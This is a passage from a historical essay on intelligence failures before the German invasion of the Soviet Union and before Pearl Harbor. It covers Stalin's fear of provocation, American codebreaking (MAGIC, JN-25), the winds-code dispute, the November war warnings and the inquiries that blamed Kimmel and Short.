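Cynthia Roberts suggests that Stalin expected any war in 1941 to start because a Soviet move had provoked Germany. He may have had 1914 in mind, when the tsar's mobilisation led the Kaiser to mobilise in turn. He had also decided that Hitler was restraining his generals. In Poland in 1939, German units had crossed the agreed line, and Hitler had ordered them back at Stalin's insistence. Roberts argues that Stalin misidentified the threat and so chose the wrong remedy. Keeping still made sense as a way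 to avoid an attack made by mistake, but it only helped Germany once Hitler had decided to invade.

This matters because a leader who fears provoking an attack must be surer that one is coming before ordering an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert would reduce the harm from a German attack by a fifth, but would provoke Hitler to attack 5 percent of the time if he did not otherwise intend to. If we ignore the smaller harm from the alert itself, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that he already intends to attack is above about 17 percent. If the alert would provoke him 25 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

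So two men who both put the chance of an attack at 30 percent could reasonably disagree about whether to order an alert. Confidence in the Red Army further raises the probability of attack needed to justify one, because an alert prevents fewer losses if the frontier will hold anyway.

Stalin's recorded words fit this explanation quite well. He asked his generals whether they wanted to provoke the Germans, suspected that a deserter was a provocation, and repeated the worry throughout Directive No. 1. But even a leader terrified of provocation could have told the air force to disperse its planes. The explanation must also include Stalin's habit of treating very different measures as a single question and his generals' fear of pressing him.

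The generals also made serious errors. Cynthia Roberts blames them for planning as if they would have several weeks to mobilise before the main battles began, although Germany had shown in Poland and France that it would not wait. They underestimated the force Germany could concentrate, overestimated their own ability to counterattack, and neglected strategic defence. Zhukov could be right about the danger and still have a bad plan for meeting it. *Trapped on the Eve of War, 1941* (Roberts 2022) has the subtitle "Stalin and his Generals Failing Separately and Together".

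### What an alert a week earlier could have saved

If Stalin had approved a full alert on 15 June, it could not have provoked the German attack, because Hitler had already scheduled it, but it might have led him to bring the date forward. An earlier attack would have helped the Soviet Union in one respect, because German tank divisions were still arriving and fewer of them would have been in place.

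The air force had the most to gain from an earlier alert. If a week of dispersal and camouflage had saved only half of the 900 planes that Khristoforov counts as lost on the ground on the first day, 450 more could have flown on the second day. German pilots were more experienced and would have shot many of these planes down later, but only after finding and fighting them.

Soldiers who had been on alert for a week could have prepared some bridges for demolition, and each bridge they destroyed would have delayed a German column for hours or perhaps days. They would also have been out of their barracks, with ammunition, when the shelling began. But many would have had poor positions to go to, because the Soviet Union had largely abandoned the fortifications on its old frontier and had not finished those on the new one.

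A week would have been too short to replace the officers lost in the purges or fix the problems in the army's tank forces. The army had re-created its large tank corps in 1940 after watching the German victory in France, but its commanders could not handle formations of that size, and the army disbanded the corps again within weeks of the invasion.

The Red Army's position is the strongest reason to doubt that an alert would have prevented disaster. Most of its forces were well forward, where German tanks could encircle them. By 9 July, according to the History News Network, the Germans had taken more than 287,000 prisoners west of Minsk. An alert under the existing war plan would have sent more units toward the border, and even more men might have been encircled. To avoid that, Stalin would have had to pull much of the army back and prepare to defend in depth. Neither he nor his generals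 had planned for this, and nobody could have organised it in a week.

An alert on 15 June would probably have saved hundreds of aircraft, some bridges and many of the soldiers who died or surrendered in the first hours, but not prevented the great encirclements. Directive No. 1 ordered commanders to scatter and hide their planes before dawn, and Stalin could have sent that instruction a week earlier without moving any divisions.

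## What American codebreakers knew of Japanese plans

Stalin had to judge whether his agents were honest and well informed. Officials in Washington had less of that problem, because MAGIC let them read Japan's own diplomatic telegrams. They learned from these that Japan was close to war. But the attack on Pearl Harbor was a naval operation, and the Japanese navy used a code that the Americans could barely read.

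### How MAGIC worked

Besides PURPLE, the Japanese foreign ministry used slower codes, worked by hand, for consulates such as the one in Honolulu. In one of these, which the Americans called J-19, a clerk replaced words with groups of letters and then scrambled the letters in a set pattern.

*West Wind Clear* (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes how Frank Rowlett led the Army team that spent eighteen months solving PURPLE. The team had no Japanese machine to copy, so it built its own device to do the same job.

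An Army or Navy listening station copied each message from the radio and sent it to Washington by teleprinter or mail. Codebreakers worked out the cipher setting, a linguist translated the text, and an officer chose which translations to circulate. The Navy handled messages from odd-numbered days and the Army those from even-numbered days. PURPLE messages always came first, so those in lesser systems could wait days or even weeks.

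Messengers carried the finished translations to a short list of readers: Roosevelt, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, Marshall, Stark, and a few senior planners and intelligence officers. Slackman (1981) explains in *Surprise at Pearl Harbor* that each reader had to return his copy to the messenger, so no policymaker could compare the messages side by side. These busy men had to rely on their memory of earlier messages, and the junior analysts who might have compared them did not know that MAGIC existed. The secrecy had a good purpose, since Japan would have changed its ciphers if it had learned that the Americans were reading them.

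MAGIC gave these readers a good view of Japanese diplomacy. In November Tokyo gave its negotiators in Washington a deadline, after which, it said, "things are automatically going to happen" (quoted in a 1983 U.S. Naval Institute article). Tokyo also ordered its diplomats to burn their codebooks. But it had not told them about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so their messages could not reveal it. According to the same article, American codebreakers could not read the messages of Japan's military and naval attachés until 1943.

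Slackman found no mention of Pearl Harbor or Hawaii in any PURPLE message. Lieutenant Commander Alwin Kramer, the Navy's chief translator of these messages, inferred from them that Japan was preparing to attack the Kra Isthmus, the narrow strip of land joining Thailand to Malaya. Japanese troops did land there on the day of the Hawaiian attack. *More to the Story* (Stobie, 2007) argues that American intelligence understood Japan's plans for South-East Asia far better than most historians admit.

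### The naval code JN-25

In June 1939, the Japanese navy introduced a code that the Americans later named JN-25. A clerk looked up each word's five-digit number in a codebook, then took another five-digit number from a second book and added the two digit by digit, without carrying. If the first number was 75381 and the second was 34795, he sent 09076. The clerk who received the message subtracted the second number to recover the first.

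A codebreaker had to undo both steps. By 1941 the Americans and the British had worked out many of the numbers in the second book, but removing those left code numbers whose meanings they still had to discover. Hanyok and Mowry write that by December the Navy had recovered about 10 percent of the meanings, which did not mean it could read a tenth of the messages. They compare the task to translating a foreign text with a random tenth of the dictionary. The Japanese also kept replacing the books, which undid much of the progress.

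Progress was slow partly because American planners had decided that Germany was the greater danger. By December 1940 the Navy could spare only two to five of its 35 codebreaking officers in Washington for JN-25. It later moved many of its codebreakers to the German naval Enigma, where they achieved little. Even with more people, the Navy might not have solved JN-25 in time.

According to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker 1994), another official history, analysts on Corregidor, an island fortress in the Philippines, could read a few current JN-25 messages, all reports of ship movements. Between early September and 4 December, American stations in the Pacific intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in JN-25 and four other systems. They forwarded these to Washington, which did not have enough people to read them.

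Navy codebreakers decrypted the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946. They learned that Japanese carriers had trained with modified torpedoes and had arranged to practice on large warships at anchor. Three of the carriers were to take extra fuel oil as deck cargo, and the navy had fitted out more tankers to refuel ships at sea. Parker concludes that the carriers were clearly preparing to attack a naval target far from Japan. He is probably right, but he already knew about Pearl Harbor when he read the messages. An analyst in November 1941 would have had to pick these few out of thousands and then work out which distant harbor Japan planned to attack.

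Analysts in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort could not read the texts of the messages, so they studied which stations were calling each other and took bearings on their transmitters. For much of 1941 they could identify individual Japanese carriers this way. On 1 November the Japanese navy changed its call signs. It also stopped naming individual units in message headings, and the analysts lost track of the carrier fleet. The station on Corregidor wrongly reported that all the carriers of the First and Second Fleets were still in the waters around southern Japan on 26 November, the day the strike force sailed for Hawaii from the Kuriles, in the far north.

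### The ship-location message of 24 September

The best clue to the target was a J-19 message of 24 September, in which Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to change how it reported on American ships. The consulate was to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas: the water between Ford Island and the arsenal, the water on the other side of the island, East Loch, Middle Loch and West Loch. Tokyo wanted to know which warships and carriers were tied up at wharves and buoys or lay in dock, and was less interested in ships at anchor. It also asked the consulate to mention, if possible, when two or more ships lay alongside the same wharf. Writers later called this the "bomb plot" message because the five areas look like a grid for an air attack.

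The Army's listening station in Hawaii had apparently copied the message and mailed it to Washington. Army translators handled the PURPLE messages first and finished translating this one on 9 October, fifteen days after Tokyo sent it.

Officers in Washington later told investigators that they had interpreted the message in different ways. Colonel Rufus Bratton, the Army's intelligence specialist on Japan, said he thought it showed unusual interest in Pearl Harbor. Kramer thought Tokyo wanted a shorthand to keep its telegrams brief. This was plausible, because the consulate replied on 29 September by proposing two-letter codes for particular docks and moorings. Other officers suspected sabotage or saw only the usual Japanese thoroughness.

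According to Slackman, intelligence officers also discounted such messages because American war plans called for the fleet to leave Pearl Harbor as soon as war began. They assumed it would have time to leave before Japanese warships could reach Hawaii, which was true only if the war began somewhere else.

Tokyo was asking similar questions about ships in the Panama Canal Zone, San Diego, Seattle and the Philippines, so officers in Washington could easily treat the Honolulu message as routine. Kimmel argued after the war that the message was different because Tokyo had not divided any other American harbor into areas or asked which ships shared a wharf there.

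Kimmel's argument is good. Someone only tracking a fleet wants to know which ships are in port and when they leave. Whether two ships lie side by side matters more to someone who wants to attack them there, since a torpedo launched from open water can reach only the outer one. The request could also have had innocent uses. For example, any naval staff would like to know which ships are in dry dock, because those cannot put to sea for some time. The message did not prove that Japan planned an attack, and it gave no date, but it should have made Pearl Harbor seem a more likely target than the other ports.

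On 15 November Tokyo also asked Honolulu to report on ships twice a week because relations with the United States had become critical. On 20 November it asked for a thorough investigation of fleet bases near the Hawaiian military reservation. The Americans translated both messages in early December. On 2 December Tokyo asked whether there were barrage balloons above Pearl Harbor and whether the warships had nets against torpedoes. This was the most alarming request, but the Americans did not translate it until after the attack.

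A joint committee of Congress investigated the disaster in 1945 and 1946. In its report, quoted in *Pearl Harbor* (Piacine, 1997), the committee criticised the intelligence and war planning staffs of both services for giving too little thought to the messages of 24 September, 15 November and 20 November. It also said they should have sent this information to the commanders in Hawaii.

### Why Kimmel and Short did not receive it

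The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) confirms that Washington never told the two commanders about the order to report the exact positions of ships. A PURPLE machine in Hawaii could not have deciphered that message, which was in J-19. Revisionists, the writers who blame Roosevelt and his advisers for the disaster, complain that Washington refused to give Hawaii such a machine. Rochefort's codebreakers were working on naval systems, so Kimmel could have learned of the message only if Washington had sent it to him.

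Washington had sent Kimmel some MAGIC material earlier in 1941, but it became more cautious because Japan might discover the codebreaking by reading American messages. Some senior naval officers also wrongly believed that Kimmel was already getting MAGIC. Piacine adds that key officers in the Navy Department rejected requests from their own intelligence staff to forward information to the commanders in Hawaii. These failures can be explained without assuming that anyone wanted the fleet to be surprised.

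Kimmel said that the messages would have alerted him to the Japanese plan if he had seen them. Slackman is sceptical of such claims and points out that Japan caught the American garrison in the Philippines unprepared, even though it had a PURPLE machine and about nine hours' notice that war had begun. But the PURPLE messages contained nothing about Pearl Harbor, whereas Kimmel would have learned from the September message that Tokyo wanted to know exactly where his battleships were tied up. He might at least have worried more about an attack on ships in port. His claim to certainty deserves some caution because he made it after losing his command and reputation.

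### The dispute over the winds code

On 19 November Tokyo told its diplomats how it would reach them if a host country cut off their telegrams. An announcer on its shortwave news broadcasts would read a false weather report. "East wind rain" would mean danger to relations with the United States, "north wind cloudy" with the Soviet Union, and "west wind clear" with Britain. History News Network reports that the announcer was to repeat the phrase twice in the middle of the programme and twice at the end. By 28 November the Americans had translated these instructions, and they began listening for the signal.

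Captain Laurance Safford, who had founded the Navy's codebreaking section and still ran it in 1941, insisted that the Navy heard the Winds message before the attack. O'Reilly's *Safford Tells His Story* quotes the opening of his prepared statement to the congressional committee: "There was a Winds message. It meant War – and we knew it meant War." In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Statement Regarding Winds Message*, he says that a station at Cheltenham, Maryland, sent the message to Washington, where he saw it typed on yellow teleprinter paper and immediately forwarded it to his commanding officer, Rear Admiral Leigh Noyes. If this was true, someone later removed every copy from the files.

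People took Safford seriously because of his reputation. Two military inquiries in 1944 accepted that the Navy had intercepted the signal on about 4 December. But Army codebreakers searched their own records that September. Their memorandum, the National Security Agency's *Evidence re "Winds Execute Message"* (1944), reports no gaps in the numbered series of translations for the period. Nobody they interviewed remembered seeing such a message, and the Navy found no written record of one either. In 1946 the congressional committee concluded that Safford was "honestly mistaken".

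Hanyok and Mowry are much harsher, concluding in the passage reproduced in O'Reilly's *The Winds Execute* that the story of the intercept was a fabrication. In their account, Safford could not remember the text of the message, so he took the three phrases from the instructions of 19 November and presented them as what he had seen. He then had to explain away the phrase about the Soviet Union, which Japan did not attack.

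The case against an early signal is strong, but the evidence about Safford's honesty is less clear. *The "Winds Code Messages"*, a commentary usually attributed to the Army codebreaker William Friedman, describes a real weather broadcast that listeners mistook for the signal until, a few hours later, they noticed that it did not follow the instructions. Safford could have remembered that excitement two years later and persuaded himself that the signal was genuine. Two senators on the committee reasonably argued that officers who believed the false signal should have acted on it before they discovered the mistake.

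Japan eventually broadcast one of the phrases, "west wind clear", which referred to Britain. A Navy memorandum released by the National Security Agency gives the time of the intercept as 00:15 Greenwich time on 8 December, nearly six hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor.

The dispute returned in the late 1970s, when Ralph Briggs, a former Navy radio operator at Cheltenham, said that he had copied the message Safford described. O'Reilly's *The Winds Controversy Resurfaces* describes how his claim revived the charge against the Roosevelt administration. Slackman, writing in 1981, thought the matter could not be decided with certainty. Hanyok and Mowry could draw on documents that earlier writers had rarely used, including the worksheets of the government monitors who had listened for the broadcast.

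Washington would have learned very little even from a genuine signal. It would have meant that Japan's relations with the United States were about to break down, which Tokyo's deadlines and the burning of codebooks already suggested. It would not have shown where Japan would attack. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the American fleet in the Philippines, did not think the message was important, because "we had already been told enough".

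### Dusko Popov's questionnaire

Another list of questions about Pearl Harbor reached the United States in August 1941. Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav businessman, pretended to spy for Germany while working for the British. The Germans sent him to New York to build a spy ring and gave him a questionnaire on microdots, which are photographs shrunk to the size of a full stop. About a third of the questions dealt with Hawaii, including its airfields, ammunition dumps, piers, dry docks, fuel stores and torpedo nets. Popov gave the questionnaire to the FBI.

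J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, did not trust Popov. When he wrote to the White House about the case in September, he drew attention to the microdots as a clever new technique but left out the questions about Hawaii. The FBI seems to have passed at least a summary of the questionnaire to Army and Navy intelligence. There is no sign that anyone compared it with the message to the Honolulu consulate.

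The questionnaire became famous in 1972, when John Masterman, who had helped run Britain's double agents during the war, published it and called it a neglected warning. Two years later Popov claimed in his memoirs that he had told the FBI to expect a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and that Hoover had shouted at him and sent him away. The FBI had no record that the two men ever met. As with Fitin's account of his meeting with Stalin, the document is more reliable than the memoir. The questionnaire contained no date and no mention of a plan to attack Hawaii.

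The German navy had no use for a map of the Pearl Harbor fuel tanks, so Germany most likely asked for one because Japan had requested its help. If so, the questionnaire and the September message both came from the Japanese navy's interest in the harbor, and they support each other less than two independent reports would. But an analyst who had seen both would have found it harder to believe that Tokyo sent the September message only to get shorter telegrams.

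### The claim that Roosevelt knew

In September 1944 the journalist John T. Flynn published a pamphlet accusing Roosevelt of plotting to provoke a Japanese attack. Flynn was a founder of the America First Committee, which had campaigned to keep the United States out of the war. Some revisionists later went further, claiming that Roosevelt knew Japan would attack Pearl Harbor and let it happen so that Americans would support going to war.

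Roosevelt had a motive for wanting the attack. He wanted to do more for Britain than Congress and public opinion would allow, and he admitted afterwards that the attack had solved many of his political problems. Slackman replies that the attack's usefulness to Roosevelt's policy does not justify concluding that he wanted it. An attack on an alerted fleet would also have brought the country into the war, with far smaller losses. Roosevelt considered Germany the main enemy, and he could not be sure that a war with Japan would lead to one with Germany. It did because Hitler declared war on the United States four days after the attack.

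Much of the other evidence is information that did not reach Hawaii. The historian Harry Elmer Barnes, whom Slackman considers the most extreme of the revisionists, accused naval intelligence of deliberately suppressing the ship-location messages, though he admitted that he had no definite proof. The translation backlog and the excessive secrecy around MAGIC adequately explain why Hawaii did not receive them, since both also affected much less important messages.

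In *Day of Deceit* (1999), the journalist Robert Stinnett made the boldest version of the claim, arguing that the Americans were reading JN-25 before the attack and followed the carriers across the Pacific by their radio signals. David Kahn, the best-known historian of codebreaking, rejected this, arguing that no codebreaker could have discovered the attack from Japanese messages because Japan never sent one saying that it would attack Pearl Harbor. The historian Stephen Budiansky found the Navy's monthly progress reports from 1941, which show that the codebreakers were still struggling to reconstruct JN-25. Parker's account supports Kahn and Budiansky, since the Navy did not decrypt the revealing messages until after the war.

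Kahn's reply is convincing about Roosevelt but a little too generous to American intelligence. A message can be useful without announcing an attack, and the Army had translated the September request two months before Pearl Harbor. The Navy had left most of JN-25 unread partly because it had assigned its codebreakers to other work.

The Naval Institute article makes the narrower claim that Roosevelt must have received a secret warning of war between 25 and 26 November. On the 25th his advisers had agreed to offer Japan a temporary compromise, but the next morning Secretary of State Cordell Hull abandoned it. Because the American intelligence archives contain no trace of a warning, the article assumes that it came directly from London. The lack of a record is poor evidence that there was a warning, and Hull may have changed his mind because the Chinese government was protesting strongly against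 any compromise. A warning that war was near would also not have shown Roosevelt where it would begin. He did not keep the danger from the fleet, since on 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a message that it explicitly called a war warning.

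## The war warnings of November 1941 and Hawaii's response

Washington sent five messages, including the war warning, to Kimmel, Short or their staffs between 24 and 28 November, and all five arrived. Both commanders accepted that war with Japan was close, but neither prepared for an air attack on Hawaii.

### What Washington told the commanders

Admiral Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, first sent a general alert (*Exhibit No. 7 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). His next message began, "This despatch is to be considered a war warning" (*Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). The Roberts Commission (1942), a presidential inquiry led by Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts, summarised the Army's messages.

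| Date | Sender and recipient | Danger | Orders | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Stark to Kimmel and others | A surprise move in any direction, perhaps against the Philippines or Guam | Inform senior Army officers | Leaks that might provoke Japan |
| 27 November | Stark to Kimmel and Hart | A landing within days in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Isthmus or possibly Borneo | Make a defensive deployment in preparation for the war plan | Nothing specified |
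| 27 November | Marshall to Short | Hostile action at any moment, in no particular place | Carry out reconnaissance and other measures Short thought necessary, and report them | Striking first, alarming civilians, revealing intentions |
| 27 November | Army intelligence to Short's intelligence officer | Probable sabotage and espionage, possible hostilities | Inform Short and his chief of staff | Telling anyone else |
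| 28 November | The Army's Adjutant General to Short | Sabotage, espionage and propaganda | Protect bases and equipment | Illegal measures, publicity and alarm |

Stark inferred his list of targets from the Japanese troops and ships gathering for a landing. The list was a fairly good guide to Japan's landings in South-East Asia. But carriers can raid a harbor without troop transports, so Stark could not tell from the transports whether Japan would also attack the fleet.

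The order to Kimmel was also hard to interpret. The war plan gave the Pacific Fleet offensive tasks, including a raid on the Japanese-held Marshall Islands within 13 days of the start of war. A "defensive deployment" in preparation for these tasks could have meant taking the fleet to sea. According to the Pentagon review *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), Kimmel thought it meant continuing to patrol around Wake and Midway and look for submarines off Pearl Harbor. He kept his ships in port with their bows toward the entrance, and nobody in the Navy Department objected.

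Like Stalin's Directive No. 1, Marshall's order to Short asked a commander to prepare without doing anything provocative. But Marshall made the priorities clearer by telling Short that the wish to let Japan strike first should not restrict him to any course that would endanger his defence.

The war warning may have partly repeated Hawaii's own analysis, and so contained less new information than it seemed to. Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, recalled in the Joint Committee's *Testimony of Capt. Edwin Thomas Layton, United States Navy* that on 24 November Kimmel had ordered a dispatch to Washington about Japanese naval forces assembling for a move south. Layton believed that this dispatch, and the reply to it from the Philippines, had helped to prompt the warning. When the warning came, he thought it was consistent with his existing view of the situation.

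Kimmel had also received many earlier predictions, some of them wrong. Slackman notes that Stark wrote twice in July that Japan would attack the Soviet Union, and warned of this again on 16 October. Layton remembered about fifty reports of this kind. On 17 October Stark told Kimmel that he did not expect the Japanese to attack the United States. Six weeks later Stark sent the war warning, which was far more urgent but still did not mention Hawaii.

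On 3 December the Navy Department told Kimmel that Japanese diplomats in Washington, London, Manila and elsewhere had orders to destroy most of their codes. A related message mentioned "purple" machines. Kimmel asked Layton what a purple machine was, and Layton had to find out.

### The known danger from the air

American officers had been thinking about an air attack on Pearl Harbor for years. In 1936 the fleet held exercises in Hawaii based on a surprise Japanese attack, and in 1938 it staged a successful mock air raid on Pearl Harbor from the northwest. In November 1940 British carrier planes torpedoed Italian warships in the harbor at Taranto.

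In January 1941 Navy Secretary Knox wrote to War Secretary Stimson that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or its base. He ranked the dangers by importance and probability, with aerial bombing first, torpedo planes second and sabotage third. He considered the defences satisfactory against all but the first two. Kimmel and Short received copies around the time they took command.

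On 31 March Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's planes in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Navy's patrol planes there, signed a joint estimate. They warned that Japan might attack before declaring war, and that the most likely and dangerous form of attack was an air raid, probably at dawn, launched from carriers within 300 miles of Oahu. The actual attack was launched from within that distance and began less than two hours after sunrise.

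*Reopen the Kimmel Case* (Gannon, 1994), a defence of the admiral, emphasises another part of the Martin-Bellinger report. The two officers said that Hawaii had too few planes to patrol adequately for long, and that a dawn attack would probably achieve complete surprise "in spite of any patrols we might be using". This helps excuse Kimmel for not finding the carriers. It also gave Short a good reason to keep his guns and fighters ready, since he could not count on much notice.

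Kimmel, Short and their main subordinates still thought the chance of an air raid was practically nil while the fleet was at Pearl Harbor. At a meeting sometime between 27 November and 3 December, Kimmel asked his war plans officer, Captain Charles McMorris, how likely a surprise air attack was. McMorris recalled answering that the Japanese would never attack that way.

This was partly because Americans underestimated Japan. Slackman reports that Army intelligence put Japanese production of combat aircraft at 200 a month when it was 426. Senior officials doubted that Japan could mount several distant offensives at once. Marshall had told Roosevelt in May that people believed Oahu to be the strongest fortress in the world.

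The Army's board of inquiry later claimed, in *Critical Period*, that the responsible officers in Washington and Hawaii had all expected an air attack. Their letters and plans show only that they thought one was possible, since officers can prepare for an attack without expecting it soon.

### Short's alert against sabotage

Short had three levels of alert. No. 1 was for defence against sabotage and uprisings, with "no threat from without". No. 2 added defence against attack by aircraft, ships and submarines, and No. 3 sent every unit to its field position. On 27 November Short chose No. 1 and kept it in force until the attack. He also ordered the Army's radar sets to operate from 4 to 7 each morning.

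Short had some reason to worry about sabotage. Army intelligence had called sabotage probable and hostilities only possible, and his own intelligence staff concentrated on internal security. A higher alert would have interrupted training, and civilians would have noticed troops and guns moving into the field. But Short chose the sabotage alert before he received the Adjutant General's message of 28 November, so the message can explain only why he kept that alert.

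The sabotage alert made an air attack more dangerous. Short's command parked its planes close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. The planes only had to be ready to fly on four hours' notice, and the Army stored its anti-aircraft ammunition some distance from the batteries. According to Dorn, only four Army fighters took off, and the Army's batteries did not come into action during the first wave. Naval gunners, who had ammunition beside them, were firing within five minutes.

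Short reported to Marshall the same day that he had alerted his command against sabotage and was maintaining liaison with the Navy. He did not mention reconnaissance, although Marshall had ordered it. Short thought the order was a mistake, because the Navy had taken over long-range searches and he assumed it was carrying them out, but he did not ask Marshall to clarify.

Nobody replied to Short's report. He took the Adjutant General's message about sabotage as a reply, though it stated that identical messages were going to all air stations. On 29 November he sent a long description of his precautions, which ended by saying that he was taking "full precautions against activities of a subversive nature" (reproduced by ibiblio). Again he received no reply. He later testified that he considered the exchange a tacit agreement that he had done all the War Department wanted.

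The War Department's failure to correct him is harder to explain than his misunderstanding. The Roberts Commission found that officers there had not noticed what was missing from his reports. Dorn suggests that Washington assumed a war warning would make the commanders more vigilant and did not check. Short's phrase about liaison may have helped mislead the department's officers, since a busy reader could easily take it to mean that he and Kimmel had arranged a joint defence. Anyone who compared his first reply with Marshall's order would have seen the problem within minutes, and the department had nine more days to correct it.

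### Kimmel's patrol planes

The joint defence plan called for the Navy to search 700 to 800 miles out from Oahu. A fleet moving at 25 knots covers 300 nautical miles in twelve hours of darkness, so carriers 600 miles away at dusk could be within striking range at dawn. The plan would take effect only when Washington or the local commanders activated it, and neither did so before the attack.

Gannon writes that searching in every direction for one day would have taken 84 planes, each flying 16 hours. The same planes and crews could not fly that far every day, so a daily search would have needed about 250. Bellinger put the number nearer 200. The Navy had 49 patrol planes fit to fly, and the 100 new ones that Washington had promised Kimmel had not arrived. By these estimates, Kimmel could have searched a little over half the circle for one day, but only a fifth to a quarter of it every day.

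Kimmel also needed the planes for the raid on the Marshalls. He had few spare parts and no spare crews. McMorris testified that the staff had considered partial patrols and judged they would be "largely token searches". The staff expected continuous flying to interrupt training and leave many planes needing engine overhauls just as the war began. Kimmel and Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who was responsible for ordering long-range searches, decided to continue training.

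Admiral Ernest King, who became the Navy's chief during the war, argued in 1944 that Kimmel should at least have searched the most dangerous sectors. The historian Gordon Prange later wrote that the Martin-Bellinger report had identified these as the north and northwest. Gannon found that the report contains neither word. Bellinger named those sectors after the war, explaining that the winds there would help carriers recover their planes while retreating. Kimmel answered King's argument by saying that an enemy who knew the search plan would approach from another direction. Japanese agents on Oahu could probably have discovered the plan.

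Gannon is right about the document, but Kimmel might have learned more by talking to Bellinger, who commanded the patrol planes and had helped write the standard report on the danger. One of Bellinger's officers testified that, in drills, they always sent the squadron in the highest state of readiness to the sector between northwest and north. According to Slackman, Kimmel never told Bellinger about the war warnings, so he made his decision without asking him.

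Kimmel had options between a full search and no search. Dorn points out that he could have sent cruisers and destroyers to watch for approaching ships. Japan used fishing boats this way, and in April 1942 they radioed a warning of the American carrier force bringing bombers to raid Tokyo.

Even a determined search could easily have failed. Layton had analysts review 72 major American carrier raids in the Pacific, which achieved complete surprise 21 times and partial surprise 32 times even though Japan was at war and looking for the attackers. Kimmel reasonably decided against searching everywhere, but his decision not to carry out even limited long-range searches after a war warning is harder to defend. Patrol Wing Two (1941) reported that half its assigned planes were on four hours' notice on the morning of the attack.

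Each commander also relied on a defence that the other was not providing. Short assumed that the Navy was searching far out to sea, Kimmel assumed that the Army was operating its radar fully, and neither asked the other. They met on 27 November and on 1, 2 and 3 December, but they discussed sending Army planes and troops to Wake and Midway rather than how to defend Hawaii. Dorn explains that they got on well but thought it improper to question each other about professional matters.

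### The missing carriers

Layton briefed Kimmel at 8:15 every morning, drawing mainly on radio analysis by Joseph Rochefort's unit. In late November, Layton was focused on the south and southwest. According to *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (Bradsher, 2018), he met Army air officers on the day of the war warning to press for wide reconnaissance of the Marshalls, Truk and Ponape.

On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs only a month after the last change, though they normally lasted about six months. In his summary, Layton described this as another step toward "active operations on a large scale", and Kimmel underlined the sentence. The next day's summary contained almost no information on the carriers. Analysts had partly identified more than 200 of the new call signs, but none of these belonged to a carrier.

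On 2 December, Layton gave Kimmel the list he had requested of Japanese fleet locations. It omitted Carrier Divisions 1 and 2 because Layton had heard no identifiable traffic to or from their commanders for at least 15 days. The two divisions included four of the six carriers then approaching Hawaii. Kimmel asked whether they could be "rounding Diamond Head", the headland beside Honolulu, without Layton knowing it. Layton replied that he hoped someone would have sighted them before then.

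Layton thought Kimmel was only emphasising how little they knew. He believed the carriers were in Japanese waters, ready to protect the operation in South-East Asia if the American fleet intervened. Listeners in Hawaii could not pick up the weak radio signals that carriers used in port, and they had not heard the carriers in July either, when Japan moved into southern Indochina. Layton also noticed that nobody was sending the missing carriers any messages. If they had been at sea under radio silence, he would have expected Tokyo to keep transmitting orders to them.

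This reasoning was sensible, and naval intelligence in Washington also placed most of Japan's heavy ships in home waters. But Layton would have heard silence whether the carriers were in port or on their way to attack, so the silence could not rule out an attack. He told the Joint Committee that his job was to evaluate information about the enemy, while the operations and war plans staff estimated what the enemy might do. McMorris, the head of war plans, had already decided that Japan would never attack Pearl Harbor from the air. Kimmel did not tell Short that the carriers were missing.

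### The official inquiries and the dispute over blame

Navy Secretary Knox flew to Hawaii and reported to Roosevelt that both commanders agreed they had not been ready for an air attack. The government relieved them of command in December 1941, and they retired early the next year at two-star rank.

The Roberts Commission heard 127 witnesses and delivered its report on 23 January 1942. It accused Kimmel and Short of dereliction of duty for failing to consult each other about the warnings and the measures the warnings required, and it called their failure to recognise the danger an error of judgment. It cleared Marshall and Stark, but its list of contributing causes included the War Department's failure to answer Short and Washington's emphasis on sabotage and the Far East.

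The commission had a strong case that the two commanders should have consulted each other, since they shared the defence of one island and had ten days to ask each other simple questions. Its public account of the intelligence was less fair. It said that investigators in Hawaii had been unable to obtain the Japanese consulate's messages, which might have been valuable, but omitted that the Army had translated the September request for ship positions and kept it from both commanders.

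In 1944 the Army and Navy held separate inquiries, which spread the blame more widely. The Navy's court concluded that Kimmel had decided against long-range patrols after careful thought, not through neglect. King overruled its findings on Kimmel. According to Kimmel's notes of a meeting that December, King admitted he had not read the testimony given to the court.

The joint congressional committee of 1946, quoted by Piacine, dropped the charge of dereliction but kept most of the criticism. It held that the commanders had the means to reduce the damage greatly, but had failed to share intelligence, coordinate their forces or search as well as their equipment allowed. It also blamed the War Department's planners for not telling Short that his alert was inadequate, and found that both departments in Washington were not alert enough on 6 and 7 December.

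Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, reviewed the case in 1995 after the families of Kimmel and Short asked the government to restore the two men's ranks. He found that many people shared responsibility, and that Kimmel and Short would have understood their position better with more intelligence and clearer orders. But they knew that war was imminent and that Japan favoured surprise attacks, and Kimmel also knew that the Japanese carriers were missing. Dorn thought this was enough to justify greater vigilance, which might not have prevented the attack but could have reduced the losses.

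Dorn's judgment is the most persuasive, although it applies differently to the two men. Kimmel had thought about the problem but lacked the planes for a full search. Short could have moved ammunition to his guns and spread out his fighters with the forces he had. But he knew less than Kimmel about the Japanese fleet, and his superiors had failed to correct the mistake he reported to them.

Dorn recommended against restoring their ranks because retirement at three or four stars was never a right and their superiors had found fault with their judgment. *1941 attack scapegoats may be cleared* (Pichaske, 1999) reported that the families' supporters were still trying in April 1999, with a resolution before the Senate to restore both men to their full wartime rank.

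## The last hours before the attack on Pearl Harbor

The war warning of 27 November gave no date. During the night and morning before the attack, officials in Washington and Hawaii received several more pieces of evidence, some of which concerned a specific hour or stretch of water.

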